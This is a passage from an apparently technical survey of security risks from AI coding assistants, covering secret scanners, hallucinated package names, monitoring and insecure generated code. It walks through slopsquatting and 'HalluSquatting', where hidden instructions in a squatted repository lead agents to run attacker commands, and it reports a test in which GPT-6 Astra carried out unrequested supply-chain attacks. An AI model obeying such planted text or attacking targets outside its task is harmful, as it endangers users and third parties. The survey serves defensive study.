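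These recall figures probably overstate the share of individual secrets that scanners find. They count files, so a scanner gets full credit for a file with three secrets even if it finds only one. The total also leaves out any secret that Apiiro's own search missed. On the other hand, Apiiro didn't try to log in with the secrets it found. It judged them by format and context, as menow.fr's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* points out, so some of the 1,122 files may contain no working secrets. Apiiro also sells secret detection and has an interest in showing that free scanners miss secrets.

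In September 2026, Hush Security, which also works in this field, published a study of about 82,000 files that configure agents' connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12% of the credential fields in these files contained hard-coded credentials. Of these hard-coded secrets, 55% had no format that would identify a vendor. This group included tokens for companies' internal MCP servers, which made up 31% of all the hard-coded secrets.

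A monitor that relied on vendor patterns alone could have caught at most 45% of these secrets. Hush found the rest by checking entropy, length, character patterns and the names next to the values. It made no login attempts either, so the number of strings that worked is unknown. The 55% also depends on how Hush classified strings without a vendor format. But Hush and Apiiro both found that agent configuration files hold many credentials that don't look like provider keys.

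### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labeled examples which strings are credentials, so nobody has to write a rule for each form of context. *IssueGuard* (2026) applies this to GitHub issue reports, in which developers describe bugs and sometimes paste in a log or configuration file that contains a live key. It uses CodeBERT, a small language model for code, trained further to judge from the surrounding text whether a string is a real secret. It aims to filter out placeholders and other harmless matches before the report goes public.

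On a test set from IssueGuard's developers, TruffleHog found 93.9% of the secrets and gitleaks found 90.2%, but only about half of what they flagged was real. IssueGuard found a similar share of the secrets, and 92.5% of what it flagged was real. This difference is large for a tool that interrupts people while they type. The developers tested IssueGuard on the kind of text they had designed it for, so its advantage may be smaller on code.

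Biringa and Kul built a classifier for code repositories. They used the older language models BERT and GPT-2 to turn each credential into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a small neural network on these lists. They chose small models so that the detector could run in a company's automated build system. They report a 13% improvement in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over the previous best detector on CredData. But the network they describe has eight possible outputs, each a kind of credential, and none for a harmless string. It is hard to see how it would reject a random-looking file hash, so the F1 score may be a poor measure of false alarms.

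OpenAI (2026) also reports tests on CredData in the model card for its Privacy Filter. The goal is to find real credentials without flagging placeholders or random strings that aren't secrets. OpenAI scores the model on either individual tokens or exact strings, and the results depend on which it uses. If a test counts tokens, a long encryption key counts far more than an eight-letter password, so a model could score well while missing most passwords.

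Large language models can do the same job from a developer's description of what counts as a secret. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 searched the public JavaScript files of 113 web applications at one organisation. A human analyst reviewed the results and added secrets that Claude had missed, bringing the total to 194. Claude had found 166 of these, a recall of 85.6%. This isn't an independent result, because Claude helped compile the list, which omits any secret that both Claude and the analyst missed.

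A classifier trained to ignore placeholders may also ignore dangerous ones, such as `your-secret-key-change-in-production`. A better rule for an assistant's output would allow `YOUR_API_KEY` but flag any dummy password that the developer's own application would accept.

### How often scanners are right

*Secrets That Survive Everything* also ran nine scanners on the same applications, and some performed very differently than on issue reports. The table compares the two tests.

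| Material | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports (*IssueGuard*) | TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| | Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| | IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Web applications (*Secrets That Survive Everything*) | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| | SecretFinder | 4.3% | 32.5% |
| | SecretSifter | 86.3% | 77.8% |

TruffleHog's precision was far higher on the web applications, but its recall was far lower, even though the researchers had added six patterns for the most common types of secret. Many of the secrets there belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud service and had forms that TruffleHog's standard rules didn't cover. On a subset of 129 secrets, the added patterns raised recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. A scanner's measured recall therefore depends as much on whether somebody has written rules for the credentials in the test as on the scanner itself.

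SecretFinder produced 63 correct alarms and 1,402 false ones. It uses broad patterns, such as any string of 32 hexadecimal digits, and finished web applications contain many identifiers and file hashes in that form. The scanner Nuclei produced no false alarms but found only 7 of the 194 secrets.

SecretSifter's lead calls for caution because the scanner's developer, Gorijala, is also first author of *Secrets That Survive Everything*, which reports the test. The paper argues that this didn't bias the results because the scanner's rules predate the list of secrets. However, a later paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), acknowledges that the developer wrote several rules already knowing which types of credentials that organisation had. The 77.8% is best read as the recall of a scanner adapted to the place where it runs. A company could adapt a scanner to its own assistant in the same way, so the figure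 has some use, but it doesn't predict how well SecretSifter would do elsewhere.

Mishra's results also varied with the material. On 700 artificial and real lines without secrets, Mishra's scanner gave 17 false alarms, while gitleaks and TruffleHog gave none. Mishra's scanner gave the fewest false alarms on the four open-source projects, but much of the difference came from its own repository, which is full of sample keys and which its rules are written to skip. On the other three projects, it gave 10 false alarms, gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

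*Argus* (2025), which proposes a detector made of several cooperating language models, reports larger numbers from ten popular repositories: 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from gitleaks. It also found that a few rules caused most of TruffleHog's false alarms in a survey of about 2,000 repositories. Anyone who runs a monitor could therefore remove many false alarms by tightening or disabling a few rules.

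None of these tests used text that an assistant had just written, so precision on generated code is largely unknown. Generated code is probably closer to repository code than to issue reports or compressed web files, but it contains more placeholders and invented keys than most repositories do.

### Live verification

A scanner can test whether a credential works by sending the provider a harmless request with it, such as a request for the account's name, and checking whether the provider accepts the request. *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation* notes that TruffleHog can test the keys it finds against the provider.

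If the provider accepts a key, the key grants access at that moment, whatever its entropy or surrounding text, so it isn't fabricated. Acceptance doesn't quite prove a leak, because a sample key from documentation can also work, as the two Stripe keys from Copilot did.

A rejected key is weaker evidence than an accepted one, because the provider gives the same response to fabricated and revoked keys. A real key may also be rejected because it works only with a second key that the scanner doesn't have, or only from certain network addresses. A monitor that treated every rejected key as fabricated would therefore miss some memorised and copied ones. Revoked keys do little direct harm, but finding one in an assistant's output is still a sign that real credentials are reaching the model or were in its training data.

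For many credentials, the scanner has no service it can contact to check whether they are valid. It can't identify the issuer of a token that has no vendor format, and it usually can't reach a company's internal server or a database on a private network. It also can't test a password for a database that isn't running yet.

Verification also sends the string to a third party. Checking a Google key with Google reveals little, because Google issued it. But 32 hexadecimal digits could be a key for any of several services, and a scanner that tried each service in turn would send a working credential to companies that didn't issue it. If the model memorised the key, testing it also means logging in to a stranger's account. Neither Apiiro nor Hush tested the credentials it found, so neither could say how many were live. Testing is easier to justify for someone who runs a monitor inside their own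 company, at least for keys that belong to the company.

Verifying a credential with its provider takes time and depends on the provider's service, so it fits better before a commit than during a completion. A monitor can run faster checks first and verify only what they flag. This reduces the number of requests, but any credential the faster checks miss will go undetected.

### Which assistants run these checks

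GitHub documents its scanning most openly, both for Copilot's inline suggestions and for the cloud agent's code. IBM says GitHub's secret scanner can check whether a detected key is active and uses Copilot to find secrets with no fixed structure. Amazon Bedrock, a gateway that rents out models, can scan answers and mask sensitive information before releasing them.

Claude Code has no such scan. Boris Cherny, who leads it at Anthropic, responded to Apiiro's study by saying that it "has not done secret scrubbing" historically and that his team would prototype basic secret scanning. He also argued that Claude Code tells Git to ignore the settings file when it creates one, so developers must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. Apiiro's data only partly fit this explanation, because Claude was a co-author of the commit that changed the file in 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories.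 The instruction to ignore the file is also stored on one developer's computer, so other developers who copy the project don't get it.

Other companies sell or give away hooks that add the missing scan. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) describes one from GitGuardian for Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot in the VS Code editor. The hook scans the developer's prompt before the model receives it and the agent's commands before they run, and it can block either. It also scans a command's output, but can then only notify the developer. Sonar's *secrets detection* describes a similar hook that runs before Claude Code or the Copilot command-line tool reads or writes a file.

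These hooks mainly check what goes into the model and what the agent does. None of the three points that GitGuardian's hook covers includes an ordinary chat answer, so a developer can copy a key from one into a file before any scanner reads it. The next chance to catch the key is when the developer commits the file.

A team can keep credentials in the settings file out of its repository without having to detect them. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule that rejects any commit that adds a file named `.claude/settings.local.json`, along with a scanner for the contents of every other file. The rule works equally well for a Google key and the password `bluewhale` because it checks only the filename. It doesn't apply to copies already in the repository, which the team has to remove first, and it doesn't catch the same password in a chat transcript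 or deployment note.

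## Invented package names and web addresses

PyPI and npm publish the name of every package they hold, but there is no public list of valid API keys. A monitor can therefore detect an invented package name far more reliably than an invented key. An invented package name is also more dangerous, because anyone can register it and make it work.

### From a plausible name to an attack

Developers tend to build package names from familiar parts, such as a framework's name and a word for the task. `jscodeshift` is a tool that automates changes across JavaScript code, and `react-codemod` is a collection of such changes for React, a framework for building web pages. A model that has seen both names can combine them into `react-codeshift`, which neither project uses. After `react-code`, the ending `shift` looks as plausible as `mod`, and nothing checks the name against the package registry as the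 model generates it.

If nobody has registered the blended name, the install command fails and the developer loses only a little time. In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits this error by asking popular models ordinary programming questions, collecting the package names in the answers and checking which ones are missing from the registry. The attacker then uploads malicious code under one of the missing names and waits for a model to suggest it to somebody else.

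The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or tamper with the model. PyPI and npm don't review first uploads or charge for them, so the main cost is the fee for querying the models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, puts this fee at about $1,160 for nearly 200,000 answers from five models.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested whether anyone would download an invented package. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some downloads probably came from automated mirrors and security scanners that fetch new packages, so the number of developers who followed a model's advice is unknown.

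### How often models invent names

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

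The researchers collected package names by searching each answer for install commands, asking the model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages would help with the original question. They compared these names with a master list from the registry. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

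An attacker needs the same name to come up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. According to Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs. (This also means that asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers would not expose them.)

Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. He collected one answer per prompt from each model, 199,840 in all.

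| Model | Invented, Python mentions | Invented, JavaScript mentions | Invented, all mentions | Answers with an invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
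| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package mention but the lowest rate per answer. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't recommend a package. The per-answer rate is the base rate for a monitor that judges whole answers. That rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because half of these prompts came from package descriptions, which invited the model to name a package.

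The best model of 2026 did no better than the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of the packages it named. But the position of open models has changed. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, invented packages at a rate within the range of the commercial models. That result applies to large models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) still finds an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with only 1.3 or 1.5 billion parameters.

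The 2024 and 2026 results aren't fully comparable, even though the prompts were identical. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements and didn't ask the models to list packages separately. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates of invented names. In 2024, models invented more names in JavaScript than in Python, but all five of Churilov's models did worse in Python. He suggests that Python's mixed naming conventions give a model more ways to assemble a wrong name, though he didn't test this.

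### Names that only looked invented

The figures above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, dated November 2026. In it he corrected errors that had inflated every earlier count, and the rates fell by about a fifth. A monitor that looks up package names could easily make the same errors.

Churilov had compared the names with package lists from 2025, so he wrongly counted as invented any package that someone registered after that date but before the model's answer. A larger error came from confusing two kinds of name. Python code that uses the image-processing package Pillow loads it with `import PIL`. The code is correct, but a program that treats the word after `import` as the package name looks up PIL instead of Pillow. He had also counted strings that no registry would accept, such as names containing spaces.

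For Claude Haiku 4.5, these corrections reduced the number of supposedly invented names from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 he removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were impossible names. The other 12 were one spelling variant and 11 names whose status he couldn't settle.

Churilov filtered out import names using a published table that maps them to packages. If a name appeared only in import statements and the table mapped it to a real package, he accepted the code as correct. If any answer included an instruction to install that name, he still treated it as suspect, because installing a package requires its exact name.

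He then checked the remaining 2,464 names against the live registries, using two sources for each. For PyPI he queried two of its interfaces, and for npm he queried the registry itself and an index called deps.dev. A name counted as absent only if both sources returned "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the sources disagreed or a request failed, he marked the name as unknown. A monitor needs the same caution, or it would report real packages as invented whenever the registry was overloaded.

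He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer and found that 161 of the names belonged to packages that already existed by then. Another 21 stayed unknown, which left 2,282 invented names.

Modules that come with Python, such as `json`, can cause the same kind of false alarm, because developers never have to install them and a package list may not include them. None of Churilov's candidates was such a module, but in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, counting these modules as packages would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

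The naming problem also occurs in Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. A Rust package, or crate, can have one name in the registry and another in code, so Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, searched the crates' repositories for the alternative names. They also point out that naming a crate in a source file doesn't download it. The developer has to declare it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`, before Rust's tools fetch it.

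A monitor should therefore treat install commands and dependency files as more urgent than import statements. An invented import should still trigger a warning, because the program will stop with a missing-module error and an agent may well respond by trying to install a package with that name.

### The names that all five models invent

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at once. A monitor with a short blocklist could also catch a large share of such mentions without contacting a registry, at least on similar prompts.

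Outsiders can't register some of these names. Four of the npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix, or scope, under which only the organisation behind the Ember framework can publish. For the same reason, no outsider could exploit `@opentelemetry/auto`, which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented in another answer. PyPI has no scopes but prohibits some names. Its security team told Churilov that its rules allowed 41 of the names on his earlier, longer list to be registered.

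Churilov meant to keep the list private. He sent it to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026, and the next day he published it by mistake in the project's public files, where it stayed until November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Within about six months, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group.

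His main comparison matched names by length and by how often the models produced them. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%, and few people may have seen the list, since its archived copy had 20 downloads.

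It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One package carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers and defenders register names too.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once hosted malware. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders before the test, and the other ten had disappeared from PyPI. Churilov does not count these names as invented because packages had existed under them. A monitor that looks up names in the registry will pass the 13 placeholders as ordinary packages unless it also checks a database of known malware.

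### Restricting the model to real names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues in four steps that developers of assistants can eliminate invented package names, but not most other hallucinations.

1. At any moment, a registry holds a finite number of names and can list them all.
2. A program can therefore decide whether any given string is a valid name by checking the list.
3. It can also decide, for any unfinished name, whether at least one name on the list begins that way.
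4. If it blocks every token that would lead off the list, the model cannot complete an invented name.

The second step is what makes the validity of a name "decidable". API keys and most facts have no such public list.

PackMonitor, the program that Liu and colleagues built on this argument, runs while the model is decoding. A parser follows the answer token by token and tracks whether the model is writing prose or code. Only when a line of code begins with `pip install` does it treat each remaining word on that line as a package name and restrict what the model can write. Applying the restriction everywhere would prevent the model from writing ordinary sentences.

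The program stores the list as a deterministic finite automaton, a network of states in which each character leads to the next state. Names with the same beginning share a path until they differ. Suppose the list held only `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. After `react-code`, the automaton would accept only the letter `m`. A model writes tokens of several characters, so PackMonitor runs each token in the vocabulary through the automaton, character by character, and allows only those that stay on a path. It allows a space or a line break only at the end of a complete name.

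It then masks the other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. If $A(s)$ is the set of tokens allowed in state $s$ and $p(v)$ is the model's original probability for token $v$, the new probability is

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model gave `shift` a probability of 0.6 and `mod` 0.3, and only `mod` fitted the list, the mask would raise the probability of `mod` to 1 and the model would write `react-codemod`.

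Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a list of 706,618 PyPI names. The models invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they recommended without PackMonitor, and none with it. The zero follows from the design, since the list that restricts the models also defines which names count as invented. The test does show that the parser didn't miss any install commands in these answers.

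PackMonitor builds the automaton once, which takes about 4.4 seconds, and afterwards loads a saved copy in less than a tenth of a second. Liu and colleagues state that PackMonitor adds 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. Their measurements fit that range for four of the models, but CodeLlama's average time rose by about 0.58 seconds, from 2.43 to 3.01.

Other methods reduce the number of invented package names but don't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, retrieval, which adds the names of real packages to the prompt, cut the average rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. It helped much less in PackMonitor's tests, where one model did slightly worse with it. Zheng and colleagues found it ineffective for Rust.

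Retraining has a larger effect but can make the model worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented names, which cut its rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66%. But the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only the parts of the network that most affect the choice between real and invented names. The method cut the rate by 65.4% on new requests for package recommendations, but by only 12.8% when the models wrote code.

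PackMonitor left every model's HumanEval score unchanged. This result is reassuring about the parser but is little evidence about the packages, because HumanEval problems involve short, self-contained functions, where the restriction would hardly ever have applied.

The guarantee is also narrow. Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not on dependency files or agents. Masking requires control over the decoding procedure, which the developer has with an open model but not with a hosted one such as Claude. Users of hosted models can instead look up the package name after the model generates it, for instance with a hook that runs before the install command.

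With the later lookup, the command stops if the package doesn't exist, and the agent or the developer can reconsider. A masked model has to finish the command with some real name. In the example, `react-codemod` may not be what the developer needed, and an installation that would have failed now succeeds with a package that nobody chose. An outdated list makes this worse, because the model can't write the name of a package newer than the list and has to write a different one. The zero doesn't reflect this problem, because Liu and colleagues count any existing name as a success and didn't measure whether the packages suited the task.

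### When the name already exists

A package that exists isn't necessarily safe, because an attacker may have registered the invented name before the monitor looks it up. Spracklen and colleagues raised this objection in their first paper. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a shorter article on the same study, calls the belief in such lookups "the illusion of verification". The name passes the check, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs. An attacker can also write convincing documentation, so a developer who reads about the package may still be fooled.

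The objection applies fully to PackMonitor. Its developers recommend updating the list regularly to include new packages, but each update also adds the packages that attackers have registered since the last one.

In Churilov's data, about 99% of the package names that his models invented in April were still unregistered in November 2026, so a registry lookup would have flagged them. But unregistered names can't yet hurt anyone, and the lookup would have missed the other 1%, which had been registered and which any attack would have to use.

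An invented package name is worth flagging even if it is harmless because nobody has registered it yet. If a developer commits the name to a dependency file today and an attacker registers it next month, the next automated build may install the attacker's package. Looking up the name before the commit prevents this.

Even without an attacker, a model can recommend a real package that doesn't do what the user needs, and every study described here counts that recommendation as correct. The share of unsuitable package names is therefore higher than the 3.6% to 5.0% that Churilov measured, but nobody can measure it by checking a registry. Of the 104 names in his list, 54 are one character away from a registered package, so a one-character error can turn an invented name into an existing one, or the reverse.

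If a package name exists, developers can add further checks, such as one on the package's age. A monitor could hold any package only a few weeks old, giving security companies time to examine it. However, an attacker can wait out a fixed period, and the rule also delays legitimate new packages.

Comparing a package's registration date with the model's training cutoff would be harder to evade, because an attacker can't move the registration date back. If a model names a package from memory that was registered after the cutoff, it can't have learned about that package in training, so the match is either a coincidence or the result of squatting. This test would miss malicious packages registered before the cutoff, and it doesn't work when the agent has just read about the package on the web.

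Download counts are weaker evidence because an attacker can raise them with a script. Lanyado's test package reached 30,000 downloads in three months, more than many legitimate specialist packages. A download threshold high enough to exclude squatters' packages would also exclude much of the registry.

An allowlist deals with the objection most directly. A company approves a set of packages, and the monitor checks names against that set instead of the whole of PyPI. An attacker then gains nothing by registering an invented name. PackMonitor can use such a list without changes to its method, since the approved names are also finite. However, somebody has to examine each request for a new package, and as Spracklen and colleagues note, a company's own package store is only as good as the methods for vetting it. The model can still pick the wrong package from the list, but the likely result is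 a program that doesn't work rather than malware.

Spracklen and colleagues also advise developers to have a person verify every new package and to pin dependencies with hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of the package file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match it. Pinning protects a project if an attacker later replaces a good package, but not if the developer chose a malicious package in the first place.

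### Invented repositories and domains

Agents also download code directly from GitHub, where an address consists of the owner's account name and the project's name. Users often give an agent only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit showed how an attack they call "HalluSquatting" can exploit wrong guesses.

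The attacker chooses a new and popular project, repeatedly asks a model for its address and notes the most common wrong answer. According to *Атака HalluSquatting использует галлюцинации ИИ для создания ботнетов* (2026), an article in the Russian computer security magazine Хакер, the models often used the project's name as the owner's name too. The attacker registers the account named in that wrong address and uploads a copy of the project with hidden instructions in its description. When an agent reads these instructions, it may treat them as part of its task and run the attacker's commands in the terminal. The copied code can be clean, so a malware scan of it would find nothing.

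The researchers tested this on Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and other agents, using harmless commands. In tests that began with a request to copy a repository, the agents called tools and ran the researchers' code 20% to 65% of the time.

Reports differ on how often the models invented an address. The paper reports rates of up to 100% of requests for a repository, depending on the project and the model. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) gives a peak of 85%, but describes it as the share of requests in which the assistant chose the same wrong name. The two figures are compatible if the paper counts any wrong address and the 85% counts only the most common one. Хакер calls 85% the peak hallucination rate, but also gives an average of 92.4% for repositories created in 2025. The 85% can't be the peak if both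 figures measure the same thing.

For projects published before 2019, Хакер reports an average of only 0.9%. Kalai and Vempala's argument about arbitrary facts would predict this contrast, because nobody can work out the owner of a new project from its name, and the training data don't contain it. The peak rates therefore apply to the projects an attacker would choose, not to ordinary requests.

The same attack works on "skills", sets of instructions that users add to an agent from an online catalogue. The models invented skill names in up to 100% of requests, again depending on the skill and the model.

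Checking whether a repository exists doesn't stop HalluSquatting, because the attacker has already created the repository. The researchers recommend that agents search for a resource and verify it before downloading anything. A monitor could enforce this by checking where the address came from. It would let the agent proceed if the address appeared in the user's request or a search result, and hold the download if the model produced the address from memory. This rule needs no list of repositories and would also work for package names. However, a search result can still lead to a malicious copy.

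Models also invent web domains. According to Хакер, attackers register these domains and use them for malware or for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this attack "phantom squatting". An invented domain in generated code could do harm even if no one visits it. If a program sends requests to a made-up address for a payment service, whoever registers that domain could receive the developer's API key with every request.

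A monitor can look up when a domain was registered and treat a recent date as suspicious, as with a package. Invented addresses under a company's real domain are less of a risk, because outsiders can't register them, just as they can't publish under `@ember/`. But a domain's existence is even weaker evidence of safety than a package's, because some of the addresses that models suggest are real scam sites from their training data. These sites pass a lookup even if the monitor requires a domain to be several years old, so it has to check addresses against a list of known malicious sites to catch them.

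## Why assistants suggest insecure or malicious code

In November 2024, ChatGPT gave a cryptocurrency trader a script that contained the address of a scam site, and running it cost him about $2,500. He had asked for a bot for pump.fun, a trading site for tokens on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) traces the conversation through the chat history he published. ChatGPT's first script was for the wrong blockchain. Its second used a legitimate Solana library but left him to fill in the trading platform. He then insisted that the script buy from pump.fun, which offers no official way for other programs to trade on it. ChatGPT responded with the script that sent his order and his wallet's private key to the scam site.

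Anyone who holds a wallet's private key can spend everything in it. One user's script contained syntax errors, so he had to debug it with ChatGPT several times before it ran. Within 30 minutes, somebody had moved everything in his wallet to another address. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, he had used his main wallet and blamed his mistake on being in a hurry.

### Insecure code and malicious code

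Insecure code has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, while malicious code does something that serves an attacker. ChatGPT's script was malicious because running it gave the wallet to a thief. If the script had instead saved the private key in an unencrypted file, it would have been insecure, but a thief would still have had to get into the computer.

The script was also insecure. Chen and colleagues point out that a legitimate trading service never asks for a private key. The user's own computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature. A monitor could therefore have flagged either the scam address or the transmission of a private key. Checking for the key would have worked even if the site had been too new to appear on any list of scams.

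Neither definition depends on intent. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT meant to rob its user when it passed on the thieves' address. A monitor can check where a program sends a key, but not why the model wrote the program that way.

The aim still matters when fixing the problem, because removing scam pages from the training data won't stop a model that attacks without them. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, all simulated, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that works through software other people depend on) against targets outside its task.

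### Imitation of common weak code

Most insecure code from assistants comes from what they learned in training. Public code is full of weaknesses, and a model trained to predict it learns insecure methods along with safe ones. A developer's request rarely rules out the insecure methods, because they also produce working code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from compressed archives. The program may unpack every ordinary archive correctly, so a developer who tests it only on those will find nothing wrong, but still let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder.

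In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's short code completions for security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. Newer benchmarks test whole generated features or applications by running them to see whether they work and then attacking them.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server and handles requests from strangers. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. One application is a calculator that evaluates any expression a visitor sends. The easiest solution is to pass the expression to the programming language's own interpreter, but the interpreter will also run any command a visitor sends instead of a sum.

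OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%. Attacks designed by security experts succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model, and no more than 35% of any model's programs both worked and were secure. The true share of secure programs may be lower, because a program that withstood these attacks could still be insecure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that asks agents to add 186 features to existing Python projects. In each case, a human developer had once written the feature insecurely and somebody had later fixed it. The best-performing combination, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework, got 57% of the features working but only 11.8% both working and secure.

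LSCBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing a file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security. Some existing security tests only check the source text, so a solution could pass them by containing the right comment. To prevent agents from passing by accident or by cheating, Wu and colleagues rewrote these tests to attack the running program, and checked that vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments would fail.

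| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | February 2025 | 392 web backends | up to 60% | up to 35% |
| SusVibes | December 2025 | 186 features | 57% | 11.8% |
| LSCBench | October 2026 | 450 parts of real projects | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |

The SusVibes row gives Claude 4 Sonnet's results, and the LSCBench row covers six agents, of which Claude Fable 5 was the most secure. The latest agents are clearly much better at writing code that works than code that is safe. Even on the most favourable reading of the two LSCBench ranges, about two-thirds of every agent's working solutions failed the security tests. The rows don't show that models have become less secure, because the tasks differ and LSCBench's were selected for difficulty.

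None of these figures measures how often assistants write insecure code for everyday requests, because every task comes from a place where a security mistake is possible. In SusVibes, a person had already made one there. For most of LSCBench, the researchers preferred vulnerabilities whose fixes touched many files and lines in large projects. Some of the researchers also work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also tested on them. It ranked in the middle, so this doesn't seem to have helped it much.

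The benchmarks also don't trace any particular flaw back to the training text, so imitation is an inference. The SusVibes results fit it, since the agents often made mistakes that people had made before. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents did what was asked and the request didn't mention security. Zhao and colleagues tried naming the type of weakness to avoid, and also asking the agent to identify the risk itself. Both made the code more secure, so the agents evidently knew more about security than they had applied. But the share of working solutions fell by about 7 percentage points.

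In BaxBench, models did worse in less popular frameworks, for which they had presumably seen less code. Having few examples to imitate may therefore be a bigger problem than having flawed ones.

In LSCBench, giving agents more turns didn't lead to more secure code either. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on a rule the request leaves out. For instance, a request may not say that only a record's owner is allowed to delete the record. Good example code can't supply that rule, and a monitor that reads only the finished program can't detect that it is missing.

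### Scam addresses learned from the web

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to find out whether the wallet theft was a freak event. It works in four steps:

1. The program starts from two public lists of scam sites, with 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and keeps the 28,570 pages that are still online and contain readable text.
2. A language model reads the text of each page and writes short programming requests that the page could help to answer.
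3. A second model writes a program for each request, without access to a search engine.
4. Software extracts every web address from the program and submits it to three detection services, one of which is Google Safe Browsing. If any of the three flags an address, the program counts as malicious.

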